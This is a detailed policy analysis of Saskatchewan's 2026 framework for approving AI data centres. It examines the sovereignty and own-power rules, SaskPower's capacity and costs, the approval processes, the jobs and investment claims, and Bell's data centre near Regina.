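Most of this protection comes from the data centre's location, and would apply to a foreign-owned building too. A Canadian owner adds to it because no foreign parent can order the owner to shut the building or evict a Canadian customer. The owner can also write safeguards into its leases, such as a duty to contest foreign demands and to report them when the law allows.

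The reply is convincing about keeping a service running and physically controlling the machines, but much less so about disclosure. A tenant can copy a file to the United States in seconds, and if a US court has ordered secrecy, no Canadian court will hear of the demand in time to intervene. Leases and approval conditions could help, but only if somebody negotiates them first. Beveridge accepts that Saskatchewan had leverage because Bell needed its electricity, but complains that the province did not use that leverage to get binding terms. Beveridge has the stronger argument on whether US authorities can obtain the data, the danger Harrison's claim about Canadian law is supposed to address.

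### What the sovereignty principle requires

The framework's second principle does not settle which definition applies. Blakes summarises it as asking for a "strategic advantage" in protecting the country's data storage and computing capacity. Harrison's statement that a project "must contribute" to Canadian sovereignty is firmer but no more specific. If the principle protects facilities, as Blakes' wording suggests, any applicant that builds in Saskatchewan would meet it, because a new data centre adds storage and computing capacity even if a US company controls every file in it. A data centre full of US tenants would not meet the principle on Beveridge's reading.

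"Strategic advantage" gives an auditor no number or condition to check. Blakes' account of the principle includes no minimum share for Canadian users, no required record of data movements and no rule about foreign legal demands. An auditor can easily verify where the computers are, but that establishes only data residency. Bell's promise about chain of custody is its own commitment rather than a requirement of the framework, which does not apply to the first 300 MW.

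Beveridge had proposed a standard with four parts, most of which an auditor could test:

- **A minimum share of capacity for Canadian users.** An auditor could compare metered electricity or processor hours with the list of customers.
- **A record of data flows from entry to exit.** This would show when data left the country, although a provider under a secrecy order might be unable to explain why.
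- **Continuity when tenants change.** The leases would show whether the obligations pass to the next tenant.
- **A sovereign tier with an operator outside US corporate jurisdiction.** Corporate records would show who owns the operator and where it does business. Whether a US court could still claim power over it would need a legal opinion.

The province could add terms like these to its agreements with individual applicants without amending the framework. If it kept those agreements private, as it has with Bell, only the parties could check whether an operator was complying.

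## The rule that new data centres supply their own power

The own-power rule looks easier to enforce than the sovereignty principle, because an inspector can see whether a data centre has generators. But the wording is fairly loose. According to Blakes, applicants must "develop or arrange for" their own generating capacity, and a company could do that by contracting with somebody else's plant. Harrison described a stricter rule at the building site. In remarks that Cairns recorded, the minister said companies would have to produce the power "at their own cost, behind the fence".

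### What the applicant must build or arrange

Generation is "behind the fence" when it is on the customer's site and on the customer's side of the electricity company's meter, so the power reaches the computers without using public lines. A gas plant beside the data centre would meet both descriptions of the rule. A wind farm 200 kilometres away, under contract to the data centre, would supply power that the applicant had arranged, but it would not be behind the fence.

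The applicant pays for the plant and its fuel, but it is less clear who pays for infrastructure outside the site. SaskPower's Great Plains gas plant near Moose Jaw, which opened in December 2024, needed a 30.5-kilometre pipeline and a new meter station, according to SaskEnergy's *2024-25 Annual Report* (2025). A private plant of similar size might need the same. Blakes describes the rule as putting "a greater share", not all, of the infrastructure and supply burden on applicants.

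Neither Blakes nor Cairns mentions whether a data centre may keep a grid connection for emergencies. SaskPower holds 332 MW in reserve for the whole province, according to its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). If a 300 MW data centre lost its own plant and switched to the grid, it would use nearly all of that reserve. A full backup connection would therefore defeat much of the rule's purpose, unless the applicant paid for extra reserve or let SaskPower cut off the data centre when supplies were short.

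Selling surplus power raises fewer difficulties. SaskPower has already agreed to buy up to 62 MW of gas-fired power from the K+S potash mine at Bethune, starting in late 2026. A data centre with spare generators could make a similar deal, which would give SaskPower more capacity without having to build it. But the framework, as Blakes describes it, does not guarantee that applicants can sell their surplus.

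### Protecting the grid and exports

SaskPower's figures support the government's first reason for the rule, protecting the grid, better than its second, preserving exports to other provinces.

At the end of March 2026 SaskPower had 6,191 MW of generating capacity, including power it buys from other producers. Demand peaked at 3,825 MW during the year, and the record is 3,910 MW. SaskPower can't count on most of the gap of more than 2,200 MW. Wind and solar make up 15 per cent of the capacity and may produce little on a still winter evening. Without them, about 5,260 MW remains. SaskPower's generating units were available 82.4 per cent of the time, which reduces the figure to about 4,340 MW, and the operating reserve brings it down to about 4,000 MW. That leaves about 100 MW above the record peak, which is less than a 300 MW customer would need.

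This estimate is pessimistic, because utilities try to schedule maintenance for mild months and SaskPower can import power from its neighbours. Still, a 300 MW customer that never switched off would take a large part of the winter margin, and more than 30 applications were waiting in August. If 30 of them averaged 100 MW, they would need 3,000 MW, about as much as SaskPower supplied on average last year.

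SaskPower earned $14 million from electricity exports from April to June 2026, less than 2 per cent of its income, according to its *2026-27 First Quarter Financial Report* (2026). It imported more electricity than it exported over the same three months. The government may be thinking of future trade, since SaskPower expects to finish lines by 2027 that can carry up to 650 MW to or from the Southwest Power Pool, a US grid. However, the framework refers to exports to other provinces.

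SaskPower also has little money to build plants for newcomers. It lost $114 million in the year to March and another $125 million in the following three months. Without a $187-million grant, the annual loss would have been a record $301 million, according to CTV News' *Sask. Crown corporations report increased capital spending, rising debt*. SaskPower has applied for two rate increases of 3.9 per cent each. The first took effect on an interim basis in February 2026, and the second would follow in February 2027.

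### What a 300 MW applicant would need

A data centre that drew 300 MW around the clock would use 2,628,000 megawatt-hours a year, or about 11 per cent of what SaskPower sold in the province last year. By SaskPower's measure of typical household use, that would supply nearly 330,000 households. A real data centre would use somewhat less, because its computers would not all run at full load all the time.

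The applicant chooses 46 MW gas turbines, the size SaskPower recently added at two of its stations. Seven can produce 322 MW, which is enough if none breaks down or needs maintenance. If each turbine is available 95 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all seven will be available only 70 per cent of the time. The table shows what spare turbines would add under the same assumptions.

| Turbines | Total capacity | Hours a year with less than 300 MW available |
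|---|---|---|
| 7 | 322 MW | about 2,640 |
| 8 | 368 MW | about 500 |
| 9 | 414 MW | about 73 |
| 10 | 460 MW | about 9 |

In most of those hours six turbines would still supply 276 MW, so the operator could switch off 8 per cent of the load and keep the rest running. Faults that stop several turbines at once, such as a break in the gas supply, would make the real figures worse. An applicant whose customers expected almost no interruptions would probably want ten turbines, with about 50 per cent more capacity than the data centre uses.

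SaskPower's 370 MW Aspen gas plant, under construction near Lanigan, gives a rough guide to the price. SaskPower spent $721 million on it in the 15 months to June 2026, or about $1.9 million per megawatt. At that rate, 460 MW would cost about $900 million, more than half of what Bell is spending on its Regina facility. Aspen's final cost will be higher, because that spending covers only part of the construction, but simple turbines cost less per megawatt than a plant of its type.

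Fuel would add about $69 million a year if the data centre paid what SaskPower paid for gas-fired electricity last year. SaskPower spent $341 million on fuel and purchased power for 12,982 gigawatt-hours of that electricity, or about $26 per megawatt-hour.

Emissions depend on the type of gas plant. Burning gas releases about 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide per gigajoule of heat. A simple turbine typically needs about 10 gigajoules to generate a megawatt-hour, so it emits about half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. A combined-cycle plant, which uses the turbine's exhaust heat to generate more electricity, needs about 7 gigajoules and emits about 0.35 tonnes. Over a year the data centre would emit about 1.3 million tonnes with simple turbines or 0.9 million with a combined-cycle plant. A combined-cycle plant usually has fewer, larger units, so the applicant would need more spare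 capacity to cover the loss of one.

### SaskPower's exclusive right

An applicant that can afford its own power plant may still lack the legal right to use it. The Power Corporation Act gives SaskPower the exclusive right to supply, transmit and distribute electricity everywhere in the province except the cities of Saskatoon and Swift Current, which kept their own franchises. On-site generation also needs consent.

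The difficulty depends on who owns the plant and who uses the power. An applicant that generates electricity for its own computers supplies nobody else, so it may need only consent. If it hires another company to own the plant and sell it the power, that company is supplying electricity to a customer, which is SaskPower's business. A landlord that generates power and charges its tenants for it might face the same objection. This possibility matters because Bell, the policy's first example, is a landlord.

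Power from a distant plant would have to travel over SaskPower's lines. Since 2001 SaskPower has let competitors use its transmission system, but only to send power through the province or sell it to SaskPower's wholesale customers, the two cities with their own franchises. A data centre outside those cities is not a wholesale customer, so competitors cannot use the lines to sell it power. Unless the government changes these terms or SaskPower agrees to act as a go-between, the requirement to "arrange" power may in practice mean having a plant on the site.

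The consent requirement also leaves the government with a veto, because even a centre that needed no grid power would need permission to run its own generators.

### Gas, reactors, wind and solar

Gas is the obvious choice for steady power, but a company that orders equipment now may wait years for it. Mondaq reported waits of up to six years for generator sets and a secondary market where places in the queue are resold. An applicant that joins the queue in late 2026 might not receive its generators until 2032. SaskPower expects its Aspen plant to open by the end of 2027, but it ordered that plant long ago.

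Small modular reactors, nuclear reactors built partly in factories, would take longer. SaskPower plans two near Estevan and expects the first to operate by the mid-2030s. The model it chose produces about 300 MW, and Blakes suggests that two or more could supply a data centre. A single reactor's capacity would match the applicant's demand, but the data centre would have no power during refuelling. SaskPower allows 15 to 20 years for a large conventional reactor.

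Wind and solar farms could be ready sooner. SaskPower signed contracts last year for a 200 MW wind farm and a 100 MW solar farm, both due in late 2028. But the data centre would need far more. All the wind farms that supply SaskPower produced 2,738 gigawatt-hours last year, only slightly more than the 2,628 the applicant would use in a year. To get through three windless days on batteries alone, the data centre would need to store 21,600 megawatt-hours. A cheaper design would keep the gas turbines and run them less when the wind blew. That would save fuel and reduce emissions, but the applicant would still have to wait for the turbines.

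The federal carbon price, $110 a tonne since January 2026, adds to the cost of gas. SaskPower pays it only on emissions above a shrinking allowance. With a hypothetical allowance of 0.3 tonnes per megawatt-hour, an applicant with a private plant would pay about $58 million a year using simple turbines and $14 million using a combined-cycle plant. With no allowance, it would pay about $145 million and $101 million. Saskatchewan announced in 2025 that it was pausing the charge for industry, but SaskPower still has to pay. An applicant would need to find out which treatment its plant would get.

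Starting in 2035, Ottawa's Clean Electricity Regulations, as finalised in December 2024, limit emissions from fossil-fuelled units of 25 MW or more. The limit applies to units that supply more power to the grid than they take from it over a year, so a plant that served only its own data centre would be exempt. Selling surplus power could make the plant subject to the limit. Ottawa agreed in November 2025 to suspend the regulations in Alberta, which makes their future in Saskatchewan hard to predict.

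An applicant that supplies its own power needs approval for a power station as well as a data centre. Energi Media's *Developer Presses Ahead With Mega Gas Plant*, which covered a project at Olds, Alberta, noted that a new fossil-fuelled plant of 200 MW or more falls under the federal environmental assessment law. The developer wanted to build 1.4 gigawatts of gas generation for a data centre inside the town limits. Many residents objected, and the provincial regulator refused the plant, according to CP24's *Alberta Utilities Commission rejects power plant for Olds, Alta., data centre plan* (2026).

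### The Moose Jaw proposal

The Moose Jaw proposal shows how the province controlled data centres before the rule existed. The Carpere Valley Development Corporation, since renamed Aztec, owns the city's former Valley View Centre site and proposed homes and businesses there in 2022. In June 2025 it announced a plan worth almost $485 million to turn the site into an AI hub with data centres, care facilities and agriculture, according to MooseJawToday's *Info sheet gives more details on Valley View site redevelopment*.

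A revised plan for a 150 MW AI data centre went before a city committee on 9 June 2026. 620 CKRM reported that councillors sent it back for more information. About 6,000 people signed a petition for a pause started by Jeff Deagle, a resident, who cited the sudden change of plan, the lack of new consultation and the risk of noise for nearby homes.

A lack of electricity from SaskPower stopped a proposed AI data centre in Moose Jaw before the council decided on it. Tim McLeod, the justice minister and a member of the legislature for Moose Jaw, said that the developer had asked for up to 150 MW and that the request "was denied", CKOM (2026) reported. "Without the power, there can be no AI data centre," McLeod said. The government later said that the project was not proceeding and that it had no application before it, according to CTV News' *Sask. NDP presses government for answers on Moose Jaw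 AI data centre*.

A shortage of electricity may not have been the only reason the government refused the Moose Jaw project. McLeod also said that available capacity made Saskatchewan attractive to AI companies, and the province had recently allocated Bell twice as much power as the Moose Jaw developer wanted. According to CTV News' *Public concerns mount over proposed Moose Jaw AI project*, officials may also consider jobs, the suitability of the location and community support when they allocate power. The government did not list its reasons for the refusal, so other applicants can learn little from it.

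The own-power rule would in principle let the developer try again with its own generators. That would probably make the local dispute worse, because it would put a power plant beside the homes and parkland that the petitioners wanted to protect. The plant could also trigger a federal assessment. Four 46 MW turbines would cover a 150 MW load and stay under the 200 MW threshold, but adding a spare would bring the plant to 230 MW.

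### Coal plants and household bills

The argument over who pays for large users centres on coal. SaskPower is extending the lives of all seven of its coal-fired units at an estimated cost of $2.6 billion. This is the least precise kind of estimate, and SaskPower says the actual cost could be anywhere from $1.3 billion to $5.2 billion. In late 2025 the estimate was $900 million, according to Beveridge's article in Policy Options.

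Beveridge argues that the province committed public money partly to support Bell's data centre without securing an adequate return. SaskPower gives the coal work as one reason for higher rates in its rate application, which does not mention Bell. Harrison has said the decision to keep coal made the Bell deal possible. The price Bell will pay for electricity and the cost of the public infrastructure built for it are undisclosed, so households cannot check whether they are paying part of Bell's costs.

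Longo and Hurlbert overstate Bell's part when they write that Saskatchewan is effectively recommitting to coal "to enable a single commercial project". Harrison tied the project to two units at the Boundary Dam station, which together produce about 278 MW, less than a fifth of the coal fleet's total. SaskPower presents the whole coal programme as a bridge to nuclear power, and it would need replacements for the other five units even without Bell's project.

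Data centres did not cause SaskPower's recent losses either, since Bell's has not opened yet. SaskPower mainly blames a provincial order to stop collecting the federal carbon charge from customers in April 2025. This cut its revenue by $268 million, but it still had to pay for its emissions. Aleana Young, the NDP's critic for SaskPower, objects that other Crown corporations' profits are now covering the shortfall.

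Harrison replies to the critics that a large new customer could help limit future power costs. Much of a utility's spending, such as interest on its debt and the upkeep of its lines, hardly changes when it sells more electricity. A new customer that pays more than the extra cost of serving it helps cover that spending, but if it pays less, other customers make up the difference.

SaskPower's accounts allow a rough estimate of how supplying a data centre from coal plants would affect other customers. Its largest industrial customers, which it calls the power class, paid an average of $86 per megawatt-hour last year. At that price, a 300 MW customer running at full load would pay about $226 million a year. Fuel would cost about $124 million. Carbon payments would add at least $54 million, because they averaged about $20 per megawatt-hour across coal and gas, and coal emits more than gas. That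 leaves at most about $48 million a year for refurbishing and running the plants and connecting the customer. Other customers might gain or lose a little, depending on the price SaskPower agreed to and the final cost of the refurbishment.

Beveridge would have large users bid for scarce electricity, as British Columbia has begun to do, so that the province could charge more than its posted rate. Saskatchewan instead requires new data centres to supply their own power. This protects households from the cost of building power plants for data centres, but a data centre that buys nothing from SaskPower also contributes nothing to the utility's fixed costs. Harrison's argument about large customers therefore applies to Bell's first 300 MW but not to the applicants that must follow the rule.

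## How applications are received, judged and approved

An applicant that can power its data centre still needs approval from at least two governments. The province judges the proposal against the six principles, and the municipality decides whether to allow a data centre on the land. The project may also need an environmental assessment.

### Intake and provincial review

Saskatchewan had no single permitting process for data centres before August 2026. Developers dealt separately with the rules on electricity, the environment and other permits, as Blakes notes. The framework gives them one place to start. Cairns reported that Harrison said companies could "formally submit interest" in a project and would get a response based on the principles.

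It is unclear whether a favourable response is an approval, an offer of help with other permits or an invitation to negotiate. According to the Canadian Press report carried by CKOM, new projects would be approved or refused through the intake system. If a developer ignored a refusal, the government could still withhold its consent to on-site generation.

Blakes wrote that the government had yet to release details of the process. Neither the law firm nor the press accounts mention an application form, a deadline for the province's response, a weight for each principle or a right of appeal. These gaps affect applicants in different ways:

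- **Weights.** One applicant might be Canadian-owned and offer 200 jobs, while a foreign-owned rival offers 600. Harrison put ownership at the top of the list but also said that the government would judge each proposal on its merits, so officials could justify choosing either.
- **Deadlines.** Generators can take years to arrive. Without a date for the province's answer, a developer may have to pay for a place in the queue before it knows whether it can build.
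- **Appeals.** A rejected company could ask a court to review the decision. Courts generally check whether such a decision was reasonable, and with principles this broad the company would struggle to show that it was not.

The two bodies that run the intake also have their own interests. CIC's subsidiary SaskTel operates six data centres for cloud storage and is exploring joint AI products with Bell, so CIC may have to judge applications from competitors of SaskTel or Bell. The trade ministry's work includes attracting investment. Blakes' account of the framework mentions no independent reviewer.

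### Operating experience

Under the fourth principle, applicants should be reliable and stable and have experience in the industry, but the principle sets no minimum number of years, facility size or financial test. It also doesn't specify whose experience counts. Developers often create a new company for each large project, and that company has no record. According to Longo and Hurlbert, Bell's rezoning application came from a numbered company, a corporation with a number for a name. Officials would have to assess the business behind the legal applicant, as they presumably did with Bell.

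The type of experience also matters. A telephone company knows how to keep a network running, but it may never have operated thousands of AI processors or a power station. Experience with power stations is more relevant under the own-power rule than it was for Bell's first 300 MW.

A strict test of experience would also conflict with the preference for Canadian owners. According to CKOM, Bell's site is set to be the country's largest Canadian-owned data centre, so no Canadian company has yet run one of that size in Canada. If the province required experience at 300 MW, large American firms would be the most likely to qualify. The province can avoid this by accepting experience with smaller data centres or telecommunications networks, which is close to what Harrison described.

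### Local jobs and partnerships

The third principle gives priority to local labour, products and skills, but again sets no minimum. Cairns reported that Harrison cited Bell's arrangements with George Gordon First Nation and with post-secondary institutions as examples of suitable partnerships.

Construction provides the best evidence of local benefit so far. Longo and Hurlbert found that most of the early contractors Bell named in May were based in Regina or Saskatoon. Bell's group president, John Watson, told BNN Bloomberg that Prairie Steel, a manufacturer in Clavet, near Saskatoon, had invested $20 million in new equipment to supply the project.

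In June, Longo and Hurlbert wrote that the academic partnership agreements with the University of Regina and Saskatchewan Polytechnic were still being negotiated, with no public details of their scope, funding or governance. They also pointed out that being near a data centre does not give researchers computing time. A university could rent computing power from a data centre anywhere, so a partnership adds something only if it includes free or cheaper access, research money or student placements.

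The province considers Indigenous participation "key" to future projects, CJME reported. But its third principle encourages partnerships, participation or equity, so an applicant could follow it with a hiring agreement and offer no ownership. Bell did roughly this when it signed an agreement on participation and workforce development with George Gordon First Nation. A joint committee on jobs and procurement first met in April. That month, Policy Options found no equity share or measurable procurement target on the public record.

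### Harrison's jobs benchmark

Harrison's benchmark for "significant" jobs is probably the Bell project. According to CJME, the minister said the project and its spin-offs would create three to five jobs per "megawatt hour" of allocated power.

The unit must be a mistake, with megawatt-hours written for megawatts. A 300 MW data centre at full load uses 2,628,000 megawatt-hours a year, so three jobs per megawatt-hour would mean nearly eight million jobs, about six times Saskatchewan's population. The figures are plausible if the unit is megawatts. The table divides the job numbers in the Government of Saskatchewan's March release by 300 MW.

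| Jobs counted | Number | Jobs per MW |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 800 | 2.7 |
| Permanent, on site | 80 | 0.27 |
| Spin-off | 750 | 2.5 |
| Permanent and spin-off | 830 | 2.8 |
| All | 1,630 | 5.4 |

Harrison's range roughly matches the last two rows, rounded to three and five. Only the upper end would then include construction. Harrison did not explain the calculation, so an applicant can't tell which jobs to count.

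Whether construction and spin-off jobs count makes a large difference. Longo and Hurlbert cite a 2025 analysis of US data centres that found 0.15 to 0.35 full-time operating jobs per megawatt. At 300 MW, that would give 45 to 105 jobs, and Bell's 80 permanent jobs fall within that range. A 100 MW applicant would need 300 jobs to meet the lower end of Harrison's benchmark, but at the US rates it would employ only 15 to 35 people once it opened. At least 265 of the jobs would have to come from construction and spin-offs.

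Spin-off jobs are the hardest to verify. They make up 90 per cent of the Bell jobs that would remain after construction, yet Longo and Hurlbert found that nobody had defined or substantiated them. The framework prescribes no method for estimating these jobs and no penalty if they fail to appear, so an applicant could meet the benchmark with a generous forecast.

Adding construction jobs to permanent ones also hides how long each lasts. Suppose building takes two years and the centre then runs for 20. The 800 construction jobs would provide 1,600 years of work, the same as the 80 permanent jobs. The province could avoid this by asking for years of employment, or by setting separate minimums for the two kinds of job.

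New applicants may find the benchmark easier to meet than Bell would have, because they must also build power plants, and the workers who build and run those plants could count towards the total.

### The $12-billion figure

The third principle also calls for significant investment, and the Bell project shows how much an investment figure can depend on what it includes. According to Policy Options, Bibic told BNN Bloomberg that the value of up to $12 billion announced in March combined Bell's $1.7 billion with roughly $10 billion of tenants' hardware.

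That sum measures spending on the project, not the value Saskatchewan receives. When Cerebras or CoreWeave buys processors made elsewhere, most of the money goes to the manufacturers. Beveridge also found no publicly disclosed term requiring the tenants to stay. If they leave, they can take their machines, which account for most of the $12 billion.

Bell instead describes the figure as long-term value that includes jobs, tax revenue and wider economic benefits. The two descriptions can't both be complete, because if the building and hardware already make up nearly all of the total, little is left for anything else.

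The province's expected revenue is a better measure of what the public would get. The government estimates it at about $720 million, or 6 per cent of the headline figure, though reports of the estimate do not give the period it covers. For future applications, officials will have to decide whether to count a tenant's hardware as the applicant's investment. Counting it made Bell's project look about seven times larger.

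### Municipal approval

Municipalities still decide whether to grant a development permit, McNeil reported. The process depends on how the council's zoning bylaw classifies data centres in a district. If they are a permitted use, the developer is entitled to a permit once the project meets the standards. If they are a discretionary use, the council considers each project and can attach conditions. If they are neither, the council has to amend the bylaw before granting a permit.

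Many rural bylaws predate large data centres. The bylaw in the Rural Municipality of Buckland, near Prince Albert, does not define them or list them as a use, and several sections would need amending before the council could consider an application, according to Maxwell (2026), in *NDP question if Prince Albert on the list for an AI data centre*. In late October the councillors asked their planners for a summary of the provincial and federal rules.

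The Sherwood council rezoned Bell's 160 acres from agricultural to light industrial use and later approved a development agreement. The permit caps noise at 72 decibels, about as loud as a vacuum cleaner. Unlike the framework's general principles, a cap like this can be enforced, provided the permit specifies where to measure the noise.

Longo and Hurlbert criticise the order of Sherwood's decisions. The council rezoned the land without important technical information, on the understanding that Bell would need an approved detailed design to get construction permits. They argue that rezoning creates expectations and sunk costs, which make it harder to ask awkward questions later. A council could reduce this risk by requiring figures on power, noise and emissions before voting on the zoning.

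Small councils may not know what to ask for. The Saskatchewan Association of Rural Municipalities (SARM) has no guide or formal process for data centre applications, its president, Bill Huber, told McNeil. Councils also have a financial reason to approve data centres. Ray Orb, the reeve (equivalent to a mayor) of Sherwood, guessed that Bell's site might bring in $1 million a year in tax, compared with about $1,000 when it was farmland. Nobody has yet assessed the property, so the $1 million figure is only an illustration.

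### Environmental assessment

The framework leaves environmental assessment as it was. Saskatchewan's Environmental Assessment Act requires one for any project that meets at least one of six criteria. These include a project that would use so much of a provincial resource that others could not use it, cause widespread public concern about environmental change, or have a significant effect on the environment. The Provincial Auditor of Saskatchewan's *2026 Report* (2026) sets out the steps:

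1. The applicant may assess for itself whether the project meets any of the criteria. If it does, or if the answer is unclear, the applicant sends a description to the Ministry of Environment.
2. The ministry decides whether the project needs an assessment, which should take 20 to 30 business days.
3. The applicant proposes which studies to carry out, and the ministry reviews the list in 30 to 45 business days.
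4. The applicant does the studies, engages with the public and Indigenous communities, and writes an environmental impact statement.
5. The ministry reviews the statement in another 30 to 45 business days and gives the public at least 30 days to comment.
6. The environment minister approves the project with conditions or refuses it. The minister has no deadline.

The whole process usually takes at least a year. The ministry's three reviews take 80 to 120 business days, or roughly four to six months, and much of the rest depends on the applicant's studies.

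The first step gives the applicant a lot of influence, because a company that concludes it needs no assessment may never apply to the ministry. Bell's first phase had no provincial assessment. Bell itself assessed issues such as noise and drainage, according to Money.ca's *Saskatchewan mega AI data centre boom triggers push for stricter Big Tech regulations*.

The NDP's environment critic asked in April why there had been no assessment, and waited more than 200 days for an answer. Environment Minister Darlene Rowden replied that the ministry knew Bell had designed the project to reduce its environmental effects (Bamhour, 2026, *Saskatchewan NDP still seeking answers on Bell data centre*). Her answer is relevant to whether the effects would be significant, but does not address the criterion of public concern. Hundreds of people protested outside the Sherwood office on the day the council approved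 the development agreement. In Bell's defence, much of that opposition emerged after it had planned the project.

Future applicants are more likely to need an assessment, since they will be building power plants as well as data centres. Bell has said its expansion, which includes more gas-fired generation, will require one.

The ministry may struggle with the extra work. It had about nine staff for these assessments in January 2026 and received 14 submissions in all of 2025. If half of the 30 or so pending data centres needed an assessment, they alone would exceed the 2025 total. The auditor found the ministry's process effective overall but identified several weaknesses. In all eight cases the auditor tested for public notice, the ministry took one to six months to tell the public that a project needed an assessment, against a target of three business days. Twice it failed to hire outside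 experts when its review panel lacked the necessary expertise, a weakness that could matter for AI data centres, which are new to the province.

A federal assessment is also possible. Large fossil-fuelled power plants fall under the federal law automatically, and the federal environment minister can order an assessment of other projects, but only before work has substantially begun. Bell's contractors started clearing ground and testing piles on 21 April, the day after the council's vote. The request for an assessment is dated 8 May, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Bell AI Fabric Data Centre Project* (2026). The agency concluded in its *Vice-President's response* that it was too late to order one. The rezoning application had been public since early February, so opponents had about ten weeks to ask before work began. Residents who want a federal review of another data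 centre would be safer making the request before the council votes.

### Decisions since August

None of the more than 30 pending applications had been publicly approved or refused by mid-November. The province has not named the applicants or the proposed locations. On 12 November Senger went to Prince Albert and asked whether the city was on the list. According to Maxwell's report, Harrison replied by email, praising the Bell project and accusing the NDP of driving opportunities away, but did not identify any community.

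Local governments can't supply much of the list. Prince Albert told Maxwell that it had received nothing formal in writing, although the new owner of the city's former pulp mill had suggested it might be open to data centres on the property. In September the reeves of two neighbouring rural municipalities told McNeil that they had no applications either.

In July the NDP suggested that a company might build an AI data centre in the Rural Municipality of Corman Park, which surrounds Saskatoon (Perez, 2026, *NDP raises concerns about rumoured AI data centre*). Saskatoon's council voted to study the effects of possible projects there, Money.ca reported.

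A company may approach the province before it has settled on a site, which would explain why there are 30 applications but so few councils have seen one. The number of applications is therefore a poor forecast of construction. Some companies may have applied hoping to get power from SaskPower, and would now have to redesign their projects or withdraw.

The government has publicly backed one data centre plan since August, Bell's expansion. Asked in September whether the expansion was a done deal, Harrison credited "a very good series of discussions with Bell Canada", according to 650 CKOM. He did not mention the intake process or the principles in his answer. If Bell's expansion went through the same review as the other applications, the government has not published the result.

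### Reactions to the framework

The two municipal associations welcomed the framework, and both said the government had consulted them. Randy Goulden, president of the Saskatchewan Urban Municipalities Association (SUMA), said municipalities "must have a seat at the table" as the province puts it into practice. McNeil reported that SUMA also pushed for open communication about applicants and applications, which the province has so far not provided.

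SARM was more satisfied with the division of powers. Huber said that the framework respected local decision-making and that public consultation "should be left to the RMs" (rural municipalities). Huber also wants data centres to comply with local bylaws and be a suitable distance from homes. But a council needs to know what the province has asked of the applicant to hold a useful consultation, and SARM has no guide of its own.

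The Saskatchewan Chamber of Commerce supported the framework. Its chief executive, Prabha Ramaswamy, said that businesses and communities benefit "when investors understand the standards and decisions are made consistently", Lexpert reported. That is a good reason to have a framework, but this one sets few standards. The government included supportive statements from all three organisations in its announcement, so they were unlikely to say much about what the framework lacked.

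Senger's "six-point infographic" remark was part of a broader complaint about openness. Cairns reported that the NDP critic said details of the framework "remain nonexistent" and that transparency could not be "an afterthought". The party wants its proposed moratorium to last until the province has a proper evaluation process and meaningful consultation.

In Prince Albert, Senger also warned about power bills, citing wholesale electricity prices that had risen by more than 260 per cent in parts of the United States with major data centre developments. The warning is more relevant to Bell's first phase than to the pending applications, because a data centre that generates all its own electricity does not compete with households for power from SaskPower.

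Harrison responded to criticism about consultation by saying that the government had heard from the public and taken its views into account, and that there was "broad support" for the policy's direction. The minister also listed organisations that had helped to shape it, including chambers of commerce, municipal governments, SARM and SUMA. The associations' own accounts support that part of the reply. The claim about the public is harder to check, because the press accounts mention no published draft, public hearing or summary of public feedback, and Harrison cited no poll. Consultation with groups that represent councils and businesses does not show what residents near a proposed site think.

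### Beveridge's six conditions

In Policy Options four months before the framework appeared, Beveridge proposed six conditions for large projects. The framework shares some of their aims but fully meets none of them.

| Beveridge's condition | What the framework provides |
|---|---|
| Price scarce power by competition | No auction; new data centres supply their own power |
| Binding commitments from companies | Jobs and investment, without minimums or penalties |
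| Enforceable rules on data sovereignty | A sovereignty principle without measurable terms |
| Indigenous equity | Encouragement only |
| Public disclosure of the terms of deals | None |
| Review by a committee of the legislature | None |

The own-power rule comes closest to protecting the province from selling SaskPower's electricity too cheaply, because new data centres would buy none of it. But the province would also give up the extra revenue that an auction might have raised.

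Beveridge's model for binding commitments is BHP's Jansen potash mine, which will draw about as much power as Bell's first phase. BHP accepted binding terms on employment and procurement, and Beveridge argues that Saskatchewan could obtain them because BHP needed the province's electricity. The comparison is imperfect because a mine has to be where the ore is, while Bell could have built in another province. But Bell came mainly for the power, and Beveridge points out that only a few provinces can supply that much around the clock, so Saskatchewan probably could have asked Bell for more than it did.

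The government has less to bargain with now, because an applicant that brings its own power needs less from the Crown corporations. The applicant may still need a gas pipeline, a fibre connection and consent to generate electricity. The government could make that consent depend on job targets or an Indigenous ownership stake, and the framework doesn't prevent this.

Under the framework, CIC and the trade ministry can judge an application and agree on terms without publishing the terms or the reasons for their decision. Beveridge wanted a standing committee of the legislature to see the full terms of a deal before the government signed it. Disclosure and legislative review would cost the province little, and neither depends on who supplies the power.

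## The Bell data centre near Regina and its expansion

Bell's project near Regina is the only example of how the government treats an actual applicant. SaskPower will supply the first 300 MW, so that phase is outside the framework. The 900 MW that Bell proposed to add in September fall under it, and the government has approved them under the six principles, paNOW reported on the day of the announcement.

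### The first phase

Bell is spending $1.7 billion on the first phase, announced in March 2026, and its American tenants are supplying the computers. The Logic reported that Bell avoids buying AI chips because they are expensive and can quickly become obsolete. Bibic described Bell's approach to construction as "build when we have a contract".

Three Crown corporations support this phase. The Government of Saskatchewan described their work in March, but the commercial terms remain private.

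| Crown corporation | Contribution | Undisclosed terms |
|---|---|---|
| SaskPower | Main electricity supply and a transmission connection | Price of the electricity; cost of the connection |
| SaskEnergy | High-pressure pipeline and high-volume meter station for Bell's on-site generators | Cost of the works; terms of the gas contract |
| SaskTel | Fibre-optic link to Bell's national network; possible joint AI products | Charges; how the companies would share any revenue |

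Bell says in *Sherwood AI Campus*, a question-and-answer page dated September 2026, that it will pay its own utility connection costs and has neither requested nor received subsidies from the province or any municipality. If so, households should not be paying for the new line and pipeline. But unless the costs and contracts are published, nobody outside the deal can check whether Bell's payments cover everything the Crown corporations spend.

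Accounts of the on-site generators differ. In March the province said Bell would have gas-fired generation at the site for peak demand and backup. In September Bell said that SaskPower would supply the first 300 MW "from existing generating assets", and mentioned dedicated gas generation only for the expansion. The two accounts are compatible if SaskPower supplies the normal load and the generators run only when the grid fails, which is how most data centres use them.

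The reference to peak demand is harder to explain. If SaskPower supplies the full 300 MW, the generators have no peak to cover unless the site can draw more than that. Bell may instead plan to run them on cold winter evenings, when SaskPower has little spare power, and take less from the grid. That would help other customers, but neither Bell nor the province has described such an arrangement. The plan may also have changed between March and September. These generators are separate from the much larger gas plant that Bell needs for the expansion.

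### Sherwood's approval

The Sherwood council approved the development agreement on 20 April, according to Bell (2026). By then, the province had appointed four people to fill seats left empty by the March resignations, and these appointees made up most of the council.

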